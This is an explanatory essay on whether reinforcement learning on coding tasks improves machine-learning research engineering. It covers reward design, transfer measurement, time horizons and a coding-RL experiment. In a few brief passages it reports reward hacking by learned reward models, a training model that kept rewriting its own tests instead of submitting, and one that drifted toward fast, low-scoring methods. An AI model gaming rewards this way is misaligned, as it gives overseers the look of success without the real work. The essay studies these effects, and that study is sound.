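# How far reinforcement learning on coding tasks improves machine learning research engineering

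## Coding rewards and the work of a machine learning research engineer

Large language models learn most of what they know by predicting text. Developers then train them further to make them useful. One of the later stages is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and is adjusted by an algorithm to make high-scoring behavior more likely. When a program can work out the score on its own, for example by matching an answer against a known one or running code against tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models, introduced that name. *DeepSeek-R1*, published by the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025, showed how far the method could improve a model's reasoning in mathematics and programming.

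Programming suits RLVR because a computer can run the code and check the result. Here, coding RL means RLVR on programming tasks, chiefly contest problems and repairs to real software. The companies that do this also employ engineers to build and train models, implement experiments and reproduce other people's published results. That job, machine learning (ML) research engineering, consists largely of writing and running code, and developers want models to do more of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. So it matters whether a model that improves on coding tasks with a grader also improves at research engineering, where there is often no grader.

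### How a model learns from a checkable reward

At the start of a training step, the model makes several attempts at each task in a batch. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. DeepSeek used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone. *DRIVE* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used eight attempts at each of about 9,000 contest problems in its first stage of training.

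A program called a verifier then scores each attempt by whether, or how far, it succeeded. For code, the verifier usually runs tests. DeepSeek did not use trained reward models as verifiers for reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in a way the task's author did not intend.

Next comes the comparison. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the group-relative method that DeepSeek later used for R1. The older standard algorithm needed a second model, about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. The group-relative method drops that second model and measures each attempt against the others at the same task. The result is the attempt's advantage:

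Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Here rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, m is the mean reward of the group and s is the group's standard deviation.

Take a group of eight attempts at one programming problem, of which two pass the tests and earn 1 while six fail and earn 0. The mean is 0.25. The passing attempts lie 0.75 above it and the failing ones 0.25 below, so the average squared distance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.43. Each passing attempt therefore gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. (Some implementations divide by seven instead of eight, which gives +1.62 and −0.54; *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect how informative the estimate is.)

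Finally, the algorithm updates the model to make the text of attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the text of the others less probable. It limits the effect of any one update and penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy. The updated model then makes new attempts and the cycle repeats. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 of these cycles.

The formula gives rare successes the most weight. If only one attempt in eight passes, it gets an advantage of +2.65; if seven pass, each gets +0.38. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task, a problem that *RePO* (2025) describes for tasks that are too easy or too hard. A developer therefore needs tasks that the model already solves some of the time. When the reward arrives only at the end, every word of an attempt shares the same advantage, so if a program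 passes, training also reinforces any pointless detour in the middle of it.

Developers usually report the outcome as pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves on a single attempt. Before reinforcement learning, the model that Zhu and colleagues trained could solve 97% of 32 recent LeetCode contest problems at least once in ten tries, but its pass@1 was 58%. Afterwards its pass@1 was 65%. On 33 harder problems from the contest site Codeforces, pass@1 rose from 11.5% to 18.2%, or about two more problems solved, which Zhu and colleagues present as a relative gain of 58%.

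### Two coding tasks and their graders

DeepSeek's training data for R1 included 17,000 contest-style questions and 8,000 bug fixes from GitHub. Both are called coding tasks, but they are less alike than the name implies.

In one contest problem in *DeepSeek-R1*, the model must write a program that takes a word and a number k and counts the word's "complete" stretches. A stretch is complete if every letter in it occurs exactly k times and neighboring letters are never more than two places apart in the alphabet. For the word "igigee" and k = 2, the complete stretches are "igig", "ee" and the whole word, so the answer is 3. The word can have up to 100,000 letters, and a word that long has about five billion stretches, so a program that checks them all would be correct but far too slow.

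The grader has to catch both wrong programs and slow ones. The contest sites keep their test cases private, so DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generate inputs, including very long words and awkward ones such as a single letter repeated thousands of times. DeepSeek threw out tests that known correct solutions failed and kept sets of tests that caught known incorrect solutions. A solution is graded only on whether it gives the right output on all of these tests within the time limit, and nobody has to maintain the code afterward.

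*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collects 2,294 software repair tasks from 12 popular Python projects. Each task gives the model a complaint about the program, averaging 195 words, and a codebase averaging 438,000 lines. The human fix typically changed about 33 of those lines. To build the grader, the researchers ran each project's tests before and after the human fix and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. A model's fix must make those same tests pass, along with a median of 51 others that check whether it broke anything that used to work.

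One of their examples concerns Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. A user had reported that Sphinx formatted the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on. An early model found the right function but rewrote it to behave as if the setting were always on. A test with the setting off exposed the mistake, which someone who read only the complaint might have missed.

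Training on repair tasks can use the same rule. In *SWE-Master* (2026), the reward is 1 if a fix passes every test of both kinds and 0 otherwise, and the training discards any attempt that failed because the test machine crashed. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) object in *SWE-RM* that tests from real repositories are often too specific, and sometimes unrelated to the complaint, so a sound fix can fail. A pass/fail reward also gives a nearly correct fix the same score as a hopeless one.

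A verifier can work without tests. In *Dockerless* (2026), a second model explores the repository, gathers evidence about a proposed fix and scores the fix. A model trained with those scores resolved 62.0% of the tasks in a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, compared with 62.4% for one trained with real test results. This is encouraging for work that has no tests, but the scoring model had a reference fix to compare against, and most research has no equivalent.

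Repair also requires more supporting software than a contest problem, for which the model only has to read the problem and write a program. To repair software, a model needs a harness (also called a scaffold), which gives it instructions, a command line and editing tools, and returns the output of each command. The harness also limits each attempt. *SWE-World* (2026) allows 150 turns and 90 minutes. Because a better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model, pass@1 figures from different harnesses are not directly comparable.

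### What a research engineer does

Epoch AI, a research group, found the US government's occupational database far too broad for tracking the automation of AI research, so it drew up its own list of tasks. OpenAI uses that list to classify the work its researchers delegate to coding agents. The list has six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analyzing them, and communicating the results. Research engineering falls mostly in the building, running and analyzing phases.

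An engineer writes a training script, runs it on GPUs and watches the metrics. Bugs often produce no error message. For example, if a script shuffles the training images but not their labels, it still runs to the end, and the error falls a little at first because the model learns which labels are common. The engineer has to notice that the error curve flattens too early and suspect the data. Test examples that leak into the training set are harder to catch because they make the results look good. Once the code works correctly, the engineer tunes how large the model is, how fast it learns and how long it trains, then judges whether a one-point improvement is meaningful.

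The work falls into three kinds. One is ML engineering, where the aim is to build a model that scores well on a stated metric. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, used tasks of this kind from MLE-bench, a benchmark of 75 contests from the data science site Kaggle. One task provides tweets, each with a sentiment label such as "positive", and asks for the phrase in each tweet that carries that sentiment. The score measures how much the predicted phrase overlaps with the one a person chose.

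Implementing an experiment means turning a research question into runs that can answer it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three reward designs to find which works best for teaching a very small model to answer questions with a search tool. One design rewards only exactly correct answers, and the other two give partial credit. The engineer has to code all three, keep everything else the same, train each from several random starting points, and test the results on seven benchmarks. If another setting changes along with the reward, the runs can't isolate the reward's effect.

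Replicating a paper means rebuilding its method from the published description. *DeepSeekMath* would be a fair assignment. It gives the learning rate, the number of attempts per question (64) and the approximate number of questions (144,000). The replicator would try to match its improvement from 82.9% to 88.2% on school word problems and from 46.8% to 51.7% on harder contest mathematics. But the paper refers the reader to a different paper for the data behind its reward model, and the replicator has to work out the remaining details. If the rebuilt system reaches only 85% on the word problems, the cause may be an error in the new code, a detail the paper left out, or luck.

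### How the feedback differs

| | Contest problem | Software repair | ML engineering | Implementing an experiment | Paper replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Complete specification | A complaint, sometimes vague | A metric with no known ceiling | A question; many details open | A description with gaps |
| Time until feedback | Seconds, once the program exists | Often over half an hour | From under a second to days | As long as the training runs last | As long as the training runs last |
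| Main cost of an attempt | Generating the answer | The model's work in the repository | Training a model | Training several models | Rebuilding the code, then training |
| Noise in the score | Almost none | Crashed machines, faulty tests | Random variation between runs | Random variation, sometimes as large as the effect | Random variation and missing details |
| Grader | Hidden tests | Hidden tests | Held-out data | None ready-made | Published figures, or a rubric as in the benchmark PaperBench |

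Software repair is slow even when the check is automatic. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) classes the check as needing few resources for writing code from a description and many for resolving issues in a repository. In the *Dockerless* timings, however, the check took much less time than the model's own work, which averaged 2,308 seconds (about 38 minutes) across 7,680 attempts. The check added between 41 and 180 seconds, depending on the verifier.

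In ML tasks, much of the waiting is for experiments to run. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) presents this as the main difference from ordinary RLVR, where checking a sum or running a program takes little time or compute. Testing whether an idea improves a language model requires training one, and running a real experiment for every reward limits how far RL training can scale. The paper's method uses a second model to predict the gain, with occasional real experiments to keep the predictions accurate.

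Attempts at the same ML task also vary widely in running time, which can bias what a model learns. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on a contest to predict which online requests for a free pizza would succeed. Their system updated the model as results arrived, and fast programs returned more results per hour. The model settled on a simple statistical method that ran in under a second and stopped trying slower methods that scored better. Competitive programming doesn't have this conflict between speed and score, because a faster program is usually a better one.

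The division by s in the advantage formula can magnify small random differences in score. If eight attempts at a modeling task all submit the same script, and random variation gives four a score of 0.70 and four a score of 0.71, the mean is 0.705 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are −1 and +1. A coding task on which four attempts pass and four fail produces the same advantages. The update would therefore push the model as hard towards the lucky runs as towards the correct programs.

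Real scores can vary far more than that. On the tweet task, three runs of the same agent, built on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 0.448 with a standard error of 0.251, on a scale that ends at 1. Careful repetition helps, up to a point. In the *Small Search Agents* experiment, the exact-answer reward came last from all three random starting points, which is a usable finding. The order of the two partial-credit designs depended on the starting point, and the paper does not rank them.

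That experiment also shows why a missing grader is hard to replace. Its most useful result was the negative finding that the field's standard reward design did worst, even on the measure it directly rewards. Someone who graded the engineering by the trained model's final score would have marked those runs as failures, although the engineering deserved credit for comparing the designs fairly. A unit test could usefully confirm that each reward function returns the right number for a given answer, but no unit test can certify that a comparison was fair.

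### Should the one improve the other?

There are good reasons to expect some improvement. A research engineer's code has to run before it can produce results, and weaker models have trouble with this step. Yang and colleagues found that their small model struggled even to load the data for some image contests, and they had to give partial credit for steps as basic as importing libraries. Practice at finding the right file, reading an error message and trying again should carry over almost unchanged, especially since both kinds of work can use the same command line. RLVR may also teach habits that are useful beyond the tasks it trains on. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a model that learned to check its own reasoning and explore alternatives without being shown how.

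Mathematics provides modest evidence that gains from reinforcement learning can extend beyond the training tasks. In *DeepSeekMath*, the reinforcement learning used questions from two English-language collections, and scores on two Chinese ones also rose, from 73.2% to 79.6% and from 84.6% to 88.8%. However, arithmetic in Chinese is much more similar to arithmetic in English than judging a noisy training curve is to repairing Sphinx.

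Coding RL might also teach some habits that hurt research engineering. Early in training, the model in *SWE-Master* kept writing and revising its own tests without ever submitting a fix, so the researchers adjusted the reward to discourage this. *SWE-World* halves the reward of any attempt that ends without a submission. These choices make sense when a hidden grader will check the result. In research, the engineer's own checks are often the only ones, so a habit of stopping as soon as the code looks right could let errors through. Whether models pick up this habit would need to be tested.

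A toy calculation illustrates the limits on how much improvement to expect. Suppose a replication succeeds only if the code works and the experimental judgment is sound. If a model gets the code right 50% of the time and the judgment right 40% of the time, and the two are independent, it succeeds in 20% of attempts. If coding RL raises the first figure to 90% and leaves the second unchanged, success rises to 36%, a large gain given that the training included no replication tasks. But further coding practice can't raise success above 40% unless judgment also improves, and it is much less obvious that training against code tests would improve judgment.

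## What would count as transfer, and how to measure it

The toy calculation assumes that coding RL causes the gain, but with released models the cause has to be worked out. Cloudflare's *Moonshot AI Kimi K2.7 Code now available on Workers AI* (2026) reports that a code-focused Chinese model gained 21.8% over the previous version on a coding benchmark and 31.5% on MLS Bench Lite, which tests whether a model can invent machine learning methods. Practice at coding may have produced both gains, but a new version can differ from the old one in many ways, and the two scores may have risen for separate reasons.

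Transfer is improvement on tasks of one kind that results from training on tasks of another kind. To measure it, a researcher makes two copies of a model, gives one of them coding RL, and tests both on the same ML tasks under the same conditions:

transfer = S(M + coding RL, h, c) − S(M, h, c)

Here M is the starting model, h is the harness, c is the compute each attempt may use, and S is the average score on the ML tasks. Published comparisons often change something else as well, and its effect can be mistaken for transfer.

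### Four look-alikes

The effect of a better starting model is the one most commonly mistaken for transfer from RL. If a developer pretrains on more and cleaner text, coding and ML scores usually rise together, with or without RL. Comparing each trained model with the exact model it started from removes this effect, but differences in training recipe can still distort the comparison. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 released models with their starting models on 16 benchmarks. Models whose RL used only code gained an average of 9.5 percentage points on code and 15.4 on mathematics, while models whose RL used only mathematics gained 4.8 on code. Hu and colleagues then trained three copies of one small model with identical settings, giving each copy 40,000 problems from a single field. In this experiment, mathematics helped code more reliably than code helped mathematics,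 the opposite of the pattern in the released models.

Direct training on ML tasks is harder to rule out, because developers seldom publish their full training data. In a note for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, one of the researchers behind the time horizon (a measure explained below) points out that any task a program can grade can also be used for RL. That includes Kaggle-style contests. A clean test needs a training set known to contain no ML tasks, or two training runs that differ only in whether those tasks are present. Even then, the line between coding and ML tasks is blurry, since fixing a bug in a machine learning library is a software-repair task that also teaches something about machine learning.

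A copy of the model trained directly on the target tasks is still useful for comparison. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) used one in a small experiment on data structures. Training on building binary search trees, which keep single numbers in order, brought only small gains at building k-d trees, which do a similar job for points in a plane. Training directly on k-d trees brought much larger gains, so limited room for improvement doesn't explain the weak transfer.

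A better harness or more compute at test time can also be mistaken for transfer. Testing both copies in the same harness with the same limits removes most of this problem, but small differences in setup and luck can still have large effects on scores. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) started from Kimi K2.7 Code, which has a public score of 31.0% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 feature-building tasks. When they ran the same model in the same harness themselves, it scored 26.5%, a difference of 4.5 points without any training.

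RL can teach a model to work for longer, so the comparison should also control for compute. If the trained model uses twice as many tokens, it should be compared with a starting model that is allowed twice as many tokens. Mehta and colleagues found that the median number of steps per DeepSWE attempt fell from 150 to 98 after training, so extra steps can't explain their gain. However, steps vary in length, so token counts would be better evidence.

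The last thing that can be mistaken for transfer is contamination, where the training data contains the test tasks or their solutions. Old Kaggle contests are a risk because winners often publish their methods. Researchers can search the training data for overlaps, use tests released after the data was collected, or write new, unpublished tasks. Mehta and colleagues searched their training data and found no overlap, and four of their six benchmarks were newer than their RL data. Solutions in the pretraining data are less of a problem because both copies of the model were trained on them, so their effect mostly cancels out unless RL makes the model better at recalling them.

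A result that passes all these checks is transfer, but the coding itself may not have caused it. Mehta and colleagues mention that their group had earlier trained a model on office work, with no software tasks, and that its score on the repair benchmark SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. Perhaps any long practice with tools teaches a model to finish the tasks it starts. Training another copy of the model for just as long on something unrelated to code would show how much of a gain depends on coding specifically.

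### Proportional on which scale?

If coding RL raises both coding and ML scores in a clean experiment, one might then ask whether the ML gain is proportional, meaning that it matches the coding gain or stays at a fixed ratio to it. The answer depends heavily on how one measures gains.

Three before-and-after pairs from the experiment by Mehta and colleagues show this, one for each of three benchmarks. SWE-Bench Pro tests software repair, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests command-line work. SWE-Marathon tests building whole systems that could take an expert up to 400 hours, and a small part of it is ML engineering.

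| | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Marathon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 731 | 89 | 20 |
| Score before and after | 60.1% → 64.8% | 67.4% → 82.0% | 5.0% → 25.0% |
| Gain in percentage points | 4.7 | 14.6 | 20.0 |
| 95% interval for that gain | −0.2 to 9.7 | 1.8 to 26.8 | −3.2 to 42.3 |
| Share of the remaining gap | 12% | 45% | 21% |
| Gain in log-odds | 0.20 | 0.79 | 1.85 |

Measuring gains in percentage points gives every extra task solved equal value, so a rise from 5% to 25% counts the same as one from 75% to 95%. This is reasonable if the goal is to know how much more work gets done, but it hides the fact that a model starting at 82% cannot gain 20 points.

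Measuring the gain as a share of the remaining gap allows for that limit. On Terminal-Bench, the model gained 14.6 of the remaining 32.6 points, or 45%. This calculation assumes that a perfect score is possible. If faulty tests made a tenth of the tasks unsolvable, the real gap would be 22.6 points and the model would have closed 65% of it. For many ML tasks, such as prediction contests, nobody knows the best possible score, so this measure would need a made-up ceiling.

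Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Going from 67.4% to 82.0% raises the odds from 2.07 to 4.56 and the log-odds from 0.73 to 1.52, a gain of 0.79. This scale assumes that equal improvements in ability multiply the odds by the same factor, so it stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Any gain from exactly 0% is infinite in log-odds, so the scale can't usefully measure the same model's improvement from 0 to 5 of 66 tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.

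SWE-Marathon's gain was 1.4 times Terminal-Bench's in percentage points and 2.3 times in log-odds, but less than half as large as a share of the gap. Someone could therefore describe the same result as more than proportional or far less than proportional, with correct arithmetic either way.

The small number of tasks also makes the comparison less reliable. SWE-Marathon's rise from 5% to 25% represents an increase from one solved task to five. If the starting model had solved two and the trained model four, the gain in log-odds would have been 0.81, about the same as on Terminal-Bench. The interval for SWE-Marathon's gain includes zero, so its first place on two of the scales is weak evidence.

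Averaging can make a loss look like a gain. Hu and colleagues report that their 18 released models lost an average of 3.19 points on fields outside their training. They also report an average odds ratio (the odds after training divided by the odds before) of 1.32, which looks like an improvement. That average is above 1 only because one model has a ratio of 8.50. The other 17 average about 0.90, a small loss. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios would have avoided the problem.

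### The time horizon

Another scale replaces the share of tasks solved with the length of task a model can manage. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it at METR. They had skilled people attempt most of 170 tasks and took the typical time of the successful attempts as each task's length. For the remaining tasks they estimated the time. They then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve:

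p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so the fitted value of h is the model's 50% time horizon.

Kwa and colleagues found that models reach 80% success only on tasks four to six times shorter than their 50% horizon. If the ratio is five, a model with a two-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a 24-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a ten-hour one. Doubling its horizon would add about 0.6 to the log-odds of success on every task. If the same relationship held for the three benchmarks above, which nobody has established, their gains would correspond to horizons about 1.3, 2.5 and 8.6 times as long.

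The horizon works best for comparing models on one set of tasks, because an hour of human work is a less consistent measure of difficulty across different kinds of work. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same issues in METR's code, so the horizon depends on whose times are used. In ML work, people may also spend much of the time waiting for a training run. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and research tasks, because models are poor at interpreting images. A four-hour horizon on coding and a one-hour horizon on ML tasks would not show that the model is four times better at coding.

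Comparing growth in time horizons is safer than comparing the horizons themselves. If the human times for ML tasks are all three times too long, the horizons before and after training are both three times too long, and the growth factor is still correct. A researcher could therefore reasonably ask whether coding RL that doubles the coding horizon also doubles the ML one. The comparison fails if the error changes with task length. On a checked subset of SWE-bench, Kwa and colleagues found horizons doubling about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks over the same period. They suspect that the SWE-bench time estimates, meant to reflect experienced maintainers, are too low, especially for the easier tasks.

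The data also include little research engineering. The original set had only seven tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of ML research engineering, and all seven were eight hours long. Tasks of a single length can't determine both h and β, so those seven alone could not give an ML horizon. RE-Bench scores are continuous, but METR counted an attempt as a success only if it matched the average person's score after about eight hours, so a model that went from 30% to 90% of that level would show no improvement.

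A model's time horizon also doesn't show which kinds of task it fails. METR's page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, puts GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If most of the failures were on ML tasks, the horizon alone would not reveal it. The estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over 20, and METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

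### New ability or more reliable success

These scales describe how much a score changed. Researchers also disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or makes it more likely to produce answers it could already find occasionally. The usual evidence is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A problem a model solves 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@256 of over 99%.

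*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt (pass@1), but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR concentrates probability on solutions the model could already sample, and loses some of the rarer ones. The LeetCode result from Zhu and colleagues is consistent with this, because their model could already solve nearly all the problems within ten tries before training raised its pass@1.

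One objection is that pass@k counts answers that are right by luck. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, used another model to check the reasoning in mathematics answers as well as the final result. When they counted only soundly reasoned answers, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model at every k up to 1,024. The objection is good for mathematics, where a wrong argument can end in the right number, but weaker for code, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident and Yue and colleagues saw the same crossover there.

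*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also reports that pass@256 falls, but gives a different explanation. A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts already has a pass@256 of almost 100%. More training on that problem cannot raise the figure, but it can make the model's attempts more alike, which hurts performance on other problems. In their mathematics run, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts, but a larger number went from solved to unsolved. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem will fail all 256 attempts 60% of the time.

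Most of this evidence concerns single answers, whereas a research engineer's work takes many steps. Yue and colleagues suggested that repeated interaction with an environment might get past the limit they had found. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a model that could search a set of documents. On questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the trained model solved 81 of 100 within 64 attempts, and the starting model solved 77. Only the trained model solved five of the problems, and only the starting model solved one. If each of those six had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen 22% of the time, so the result is suggestive at most. On mathematics, which the training did not include, both models solved 84.

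The distinction between new ability and reliability may be too sharp for long tasks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that success probabilities multiply across the steps of a task. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. It completes the task about once in 27,000 attempts, and its pass@256 is below 1%. If training raises each step to 90%, the model completes the task 12% of the time. This counts as a new ability under the pass@k test, even though the model has only become more reliable at steps it already knew.

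Experiments with artificial tasks give some idea of when this happens. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model invented string operations, then trained it with RL on combinations of them. The model learned to handle new and longer combinations, and the skill carried over to a different task whose basic operations it already knew. They add in a blog post that RL on the single operations alone did not teach the model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) similarly reports that in mathematics, strong gains on separate skills did not reliably carry over to problems that needed both.

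These positions lead to different expectations about research engineering. If Yue and colleagues are right, the starting model's pass@k on ML tasks limits what coding RL can achieve. Training might turn a replication that the model manages once in 50 attempts into one it manages half the time, but the model would still fail at a replication it never managed before. If RL can build new combinations of known skills, some tasks beyond that limit should become solvable, provided the model already knows the ML-specific steps. Software repair would then be better preparation than short contest problems, because it requires a model to combine searching, editing and testing. Neither account gives much reason to expect coding RL to supply knowledge that the model lacks, such as how to recognize leaked test data. Both accounts allow pass@1 on ML tasks to rise, so a higher pass@1 would not show which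 is right.

The deciding test would be expensive to run on real ML tasks, because measuring pass@256 on a replication could take 256 sets of training runs for the model before coding RL and another 256 for the model after it. This expense also makes reliability more valuable in research than the dispute might imply. A contest programmer with good tests can generate hundreds of programs and keep one that passes, but a research engineer usually cannot afford hundreds of attempts and often has no such tests.

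## Experiments that train on code alone

No published study appears to have trained a model on code alone and then tested it on MLE-bench, RE-Bench or PaperBench, so nobody has directly measured transfer from coding RL to ML research engineering. Several related experiments train a model with coding RL and test it on other coding work, mathematics or general knowledge. The most useful is by Mehta and colleagues, because its tests include a handful of ML tasks.

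### A small dose of coding RL

Mehta and colleagues work for a company that sells training data, and their tasks came from its own collections. The company therefore benefits commercially from a good result, although they chose the final version of the model in advance and tuned nothing on the benchmarks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.7 Code* (2026) presents their starting model as a coding-focused model for long software engineering jobs, so the experiment measures what a little more training adds to a model that already specializes in code.

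The training set had 1,700 tasks. For 1,000 of them, an expert had written a detailed change request for a real codebase, and hidden tests checked each requirement. In the other 700, the model had to use a command line to produce a finished product, which hidden programs then checked. The model went through the tasks once, in 108 steps. Each step included 16 tasks with eight attempts at each, for a total of about 14,000 attempts. DeepSeek's R1-Zero was trained for nearly a hundred times as many steps. Training changed only a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, and left the model's original weights fixed.

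Their reward gave partial credit:

R = g × (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ) / n

Each F is the result of one check on the requested behavior, from 0 for a failure to 1 for a pass, and n is the number of checks. The factor g is 1 if every test of existing behavior still passes and 0 if any fails. An attempt that passes 3 of 12 checks and breaks no old tests scores 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but breaks an old test scores 0.

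Partial credit matters because a pass/fail reward gives no signal when all eight attempts get the same result. This happens most often on the hardest tasks. If each attempt has a 10% chance of passing, all eight fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and if the chance is 5%, all eight fail 66% of the time.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task with 12 checks, and none solves it. Two attempts break an old test and get a reward of 0, though one of them passes all 12 new checks. The others pass 6, 6, 9, 9, 9 and 11 checks. The mean reward is 0.52 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the advantage is −1.59 for the two attempts that broke a test, −0.06 for those that passed 6 checks, +0.70 for those that passed 9 and +1.21 for the one that passed 11. Training on these advantages can teach the model to be thorough and careful even though no attempt solved the task.

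After training, the model scored higher on all six benchmarks. Besides the three gains compared earlier, its score rose from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, from 1.4% to 12.1% on Terminal-Bench 3, and from 0% to 7.6% on Terminal-Bench 4, a corrected version of Terminal-Bench 3. When the researchers counted the two Terminal-Bench versions as one benchmark and pooled the results, the gain was 7.0 points, with a 95% interval from 3.0 to 11.0. The gain was still statistically significant (p = 0.004) when they pooled only the benchmarks released after they had collected their training data.

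However, they trained the model once and ran it once on each benchmark. Pooling the results reduces some of the random variation from testing, but it can't show how much the result would change if they retrained on the same tasks with different random attempts.

### Four changes in how the model worked

The starting model's failures on DeepSWE were mostly near misses. Its median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the new feature, and 84% of failed attempts broke nothing that had worked before. To see what training changed, the researchers read pairs of attempts from before and after training, concentrating on tasks that only the trained model had solved. They describe four new habits in the trained model.

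One was to implement the whole specification. A task about a web framework listed 20 requirements, and the eighteenth was that two functions belong to a particular object. The starting model wrote both functions but put them elsewhere in the file, so it passed 121 of 137 tests. The trained model made them part of that object and passed all 137.

The trained model also tested its code against the task's requirements, whereas the starting model tested the cases its own code handled. In one task, default values had to work for both named and unnamed functions. The starting model's code and tests covered only unnamed functions. The trained model first tested the specification's example of a named function.

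A third habit was protecting existing behavior. When asked to stop a website's pages from jumping around as they loaded, the starting model succeeded partly by deleting two components it was supposed to keep. The trained model began by noting what it had to keep.

Finally, the trained model looked for independent evidence that its answer was right. On a two-dimensional physics problem, the starting model treated the problem as effectively one-dimensional, then checked its work against data it had generated under the same assumption. The trained model picked a two-dimensional solution, worked out which input would produce it, and checked that its program recovered the solution from that input. This check exposed a fault before the model submitted its answer. On another task, which asked for a decompressor, the trained model first wrote a compressor so that it had data to decompress.

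Mehta and colleagues conclude that "a way of finishing work" transferred, since the model largely had the necessary knowledge already. This is plausible and fits the near misses well, but they looked for habits mainly in tasks where the trained model had newly succeeded, where good habits are easiest to find. They don't report how often each habit appeared across all attempts, or what happened on tasks that the starting model had solved but the trained model failed. They also didn't train a copy with a different reward, so their link between the reward and the habits is an interpretation.

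It's also unclear whether the habits require code. Their company, Surge AI, trained a model on office work, and the model got better at software repair. Surge AI gives a similar explanation for this gain, saying that the model learned to form the right goals, stick to them and keep checking its understanding of the environment.

Still, these habits would be useful to a research engineer. An engineer who misreads a paper and then tests the code against the same misreading repeats the starting model's mistake on the physics problem. A good defense is to run the training script on artificial data with a known pattern and check whether the trained model finds it. This works when the engineer can construct a case with a known answer, but it helps less in deciding whether a one-point improvement is real or which experiment to run next.

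### The ML tasks in the test

Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, list five ML engineering tasks among the benchmark's 20:

- Translate a robot-control model from one ML framework, JAX, to another, PyTorch, then make it run fast without changing its outputs.
- Rebuild a framework that evaluates text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and match its scores on 37 datasets.
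- Write a fast GPU routine for one operation in AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins.
- Fine-tune a small language model until its score on an instruction-following test rises from about 0.26 to at least 0.45, within ten hours.
- Train a small language model that fits in 32 megabytes and predicts unseen text to a set standard.

The first three are largely software engineering on ML code. When Desai and colleagues ran extra trials of the JAX translation, Claude Opus 4.7 failed all ten, usually because it couldn't finish a compatible rewrite. The last two are closer to the rest of the job, since the engineer has to choose data, settings and a training schedule and then see what works.

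Mehta and colleagues name only one of the new successes behind Kimi's rise from one solved task to five. It is the decompressor, which is not an ML task. They also scored one task as a failure for both models because it needed a type of GPU, the A100, that they didn't have. In the original version of the benchmark, the JAX translation is timed on an A100, so this was probably the missing task. (They used a slightly later version.)

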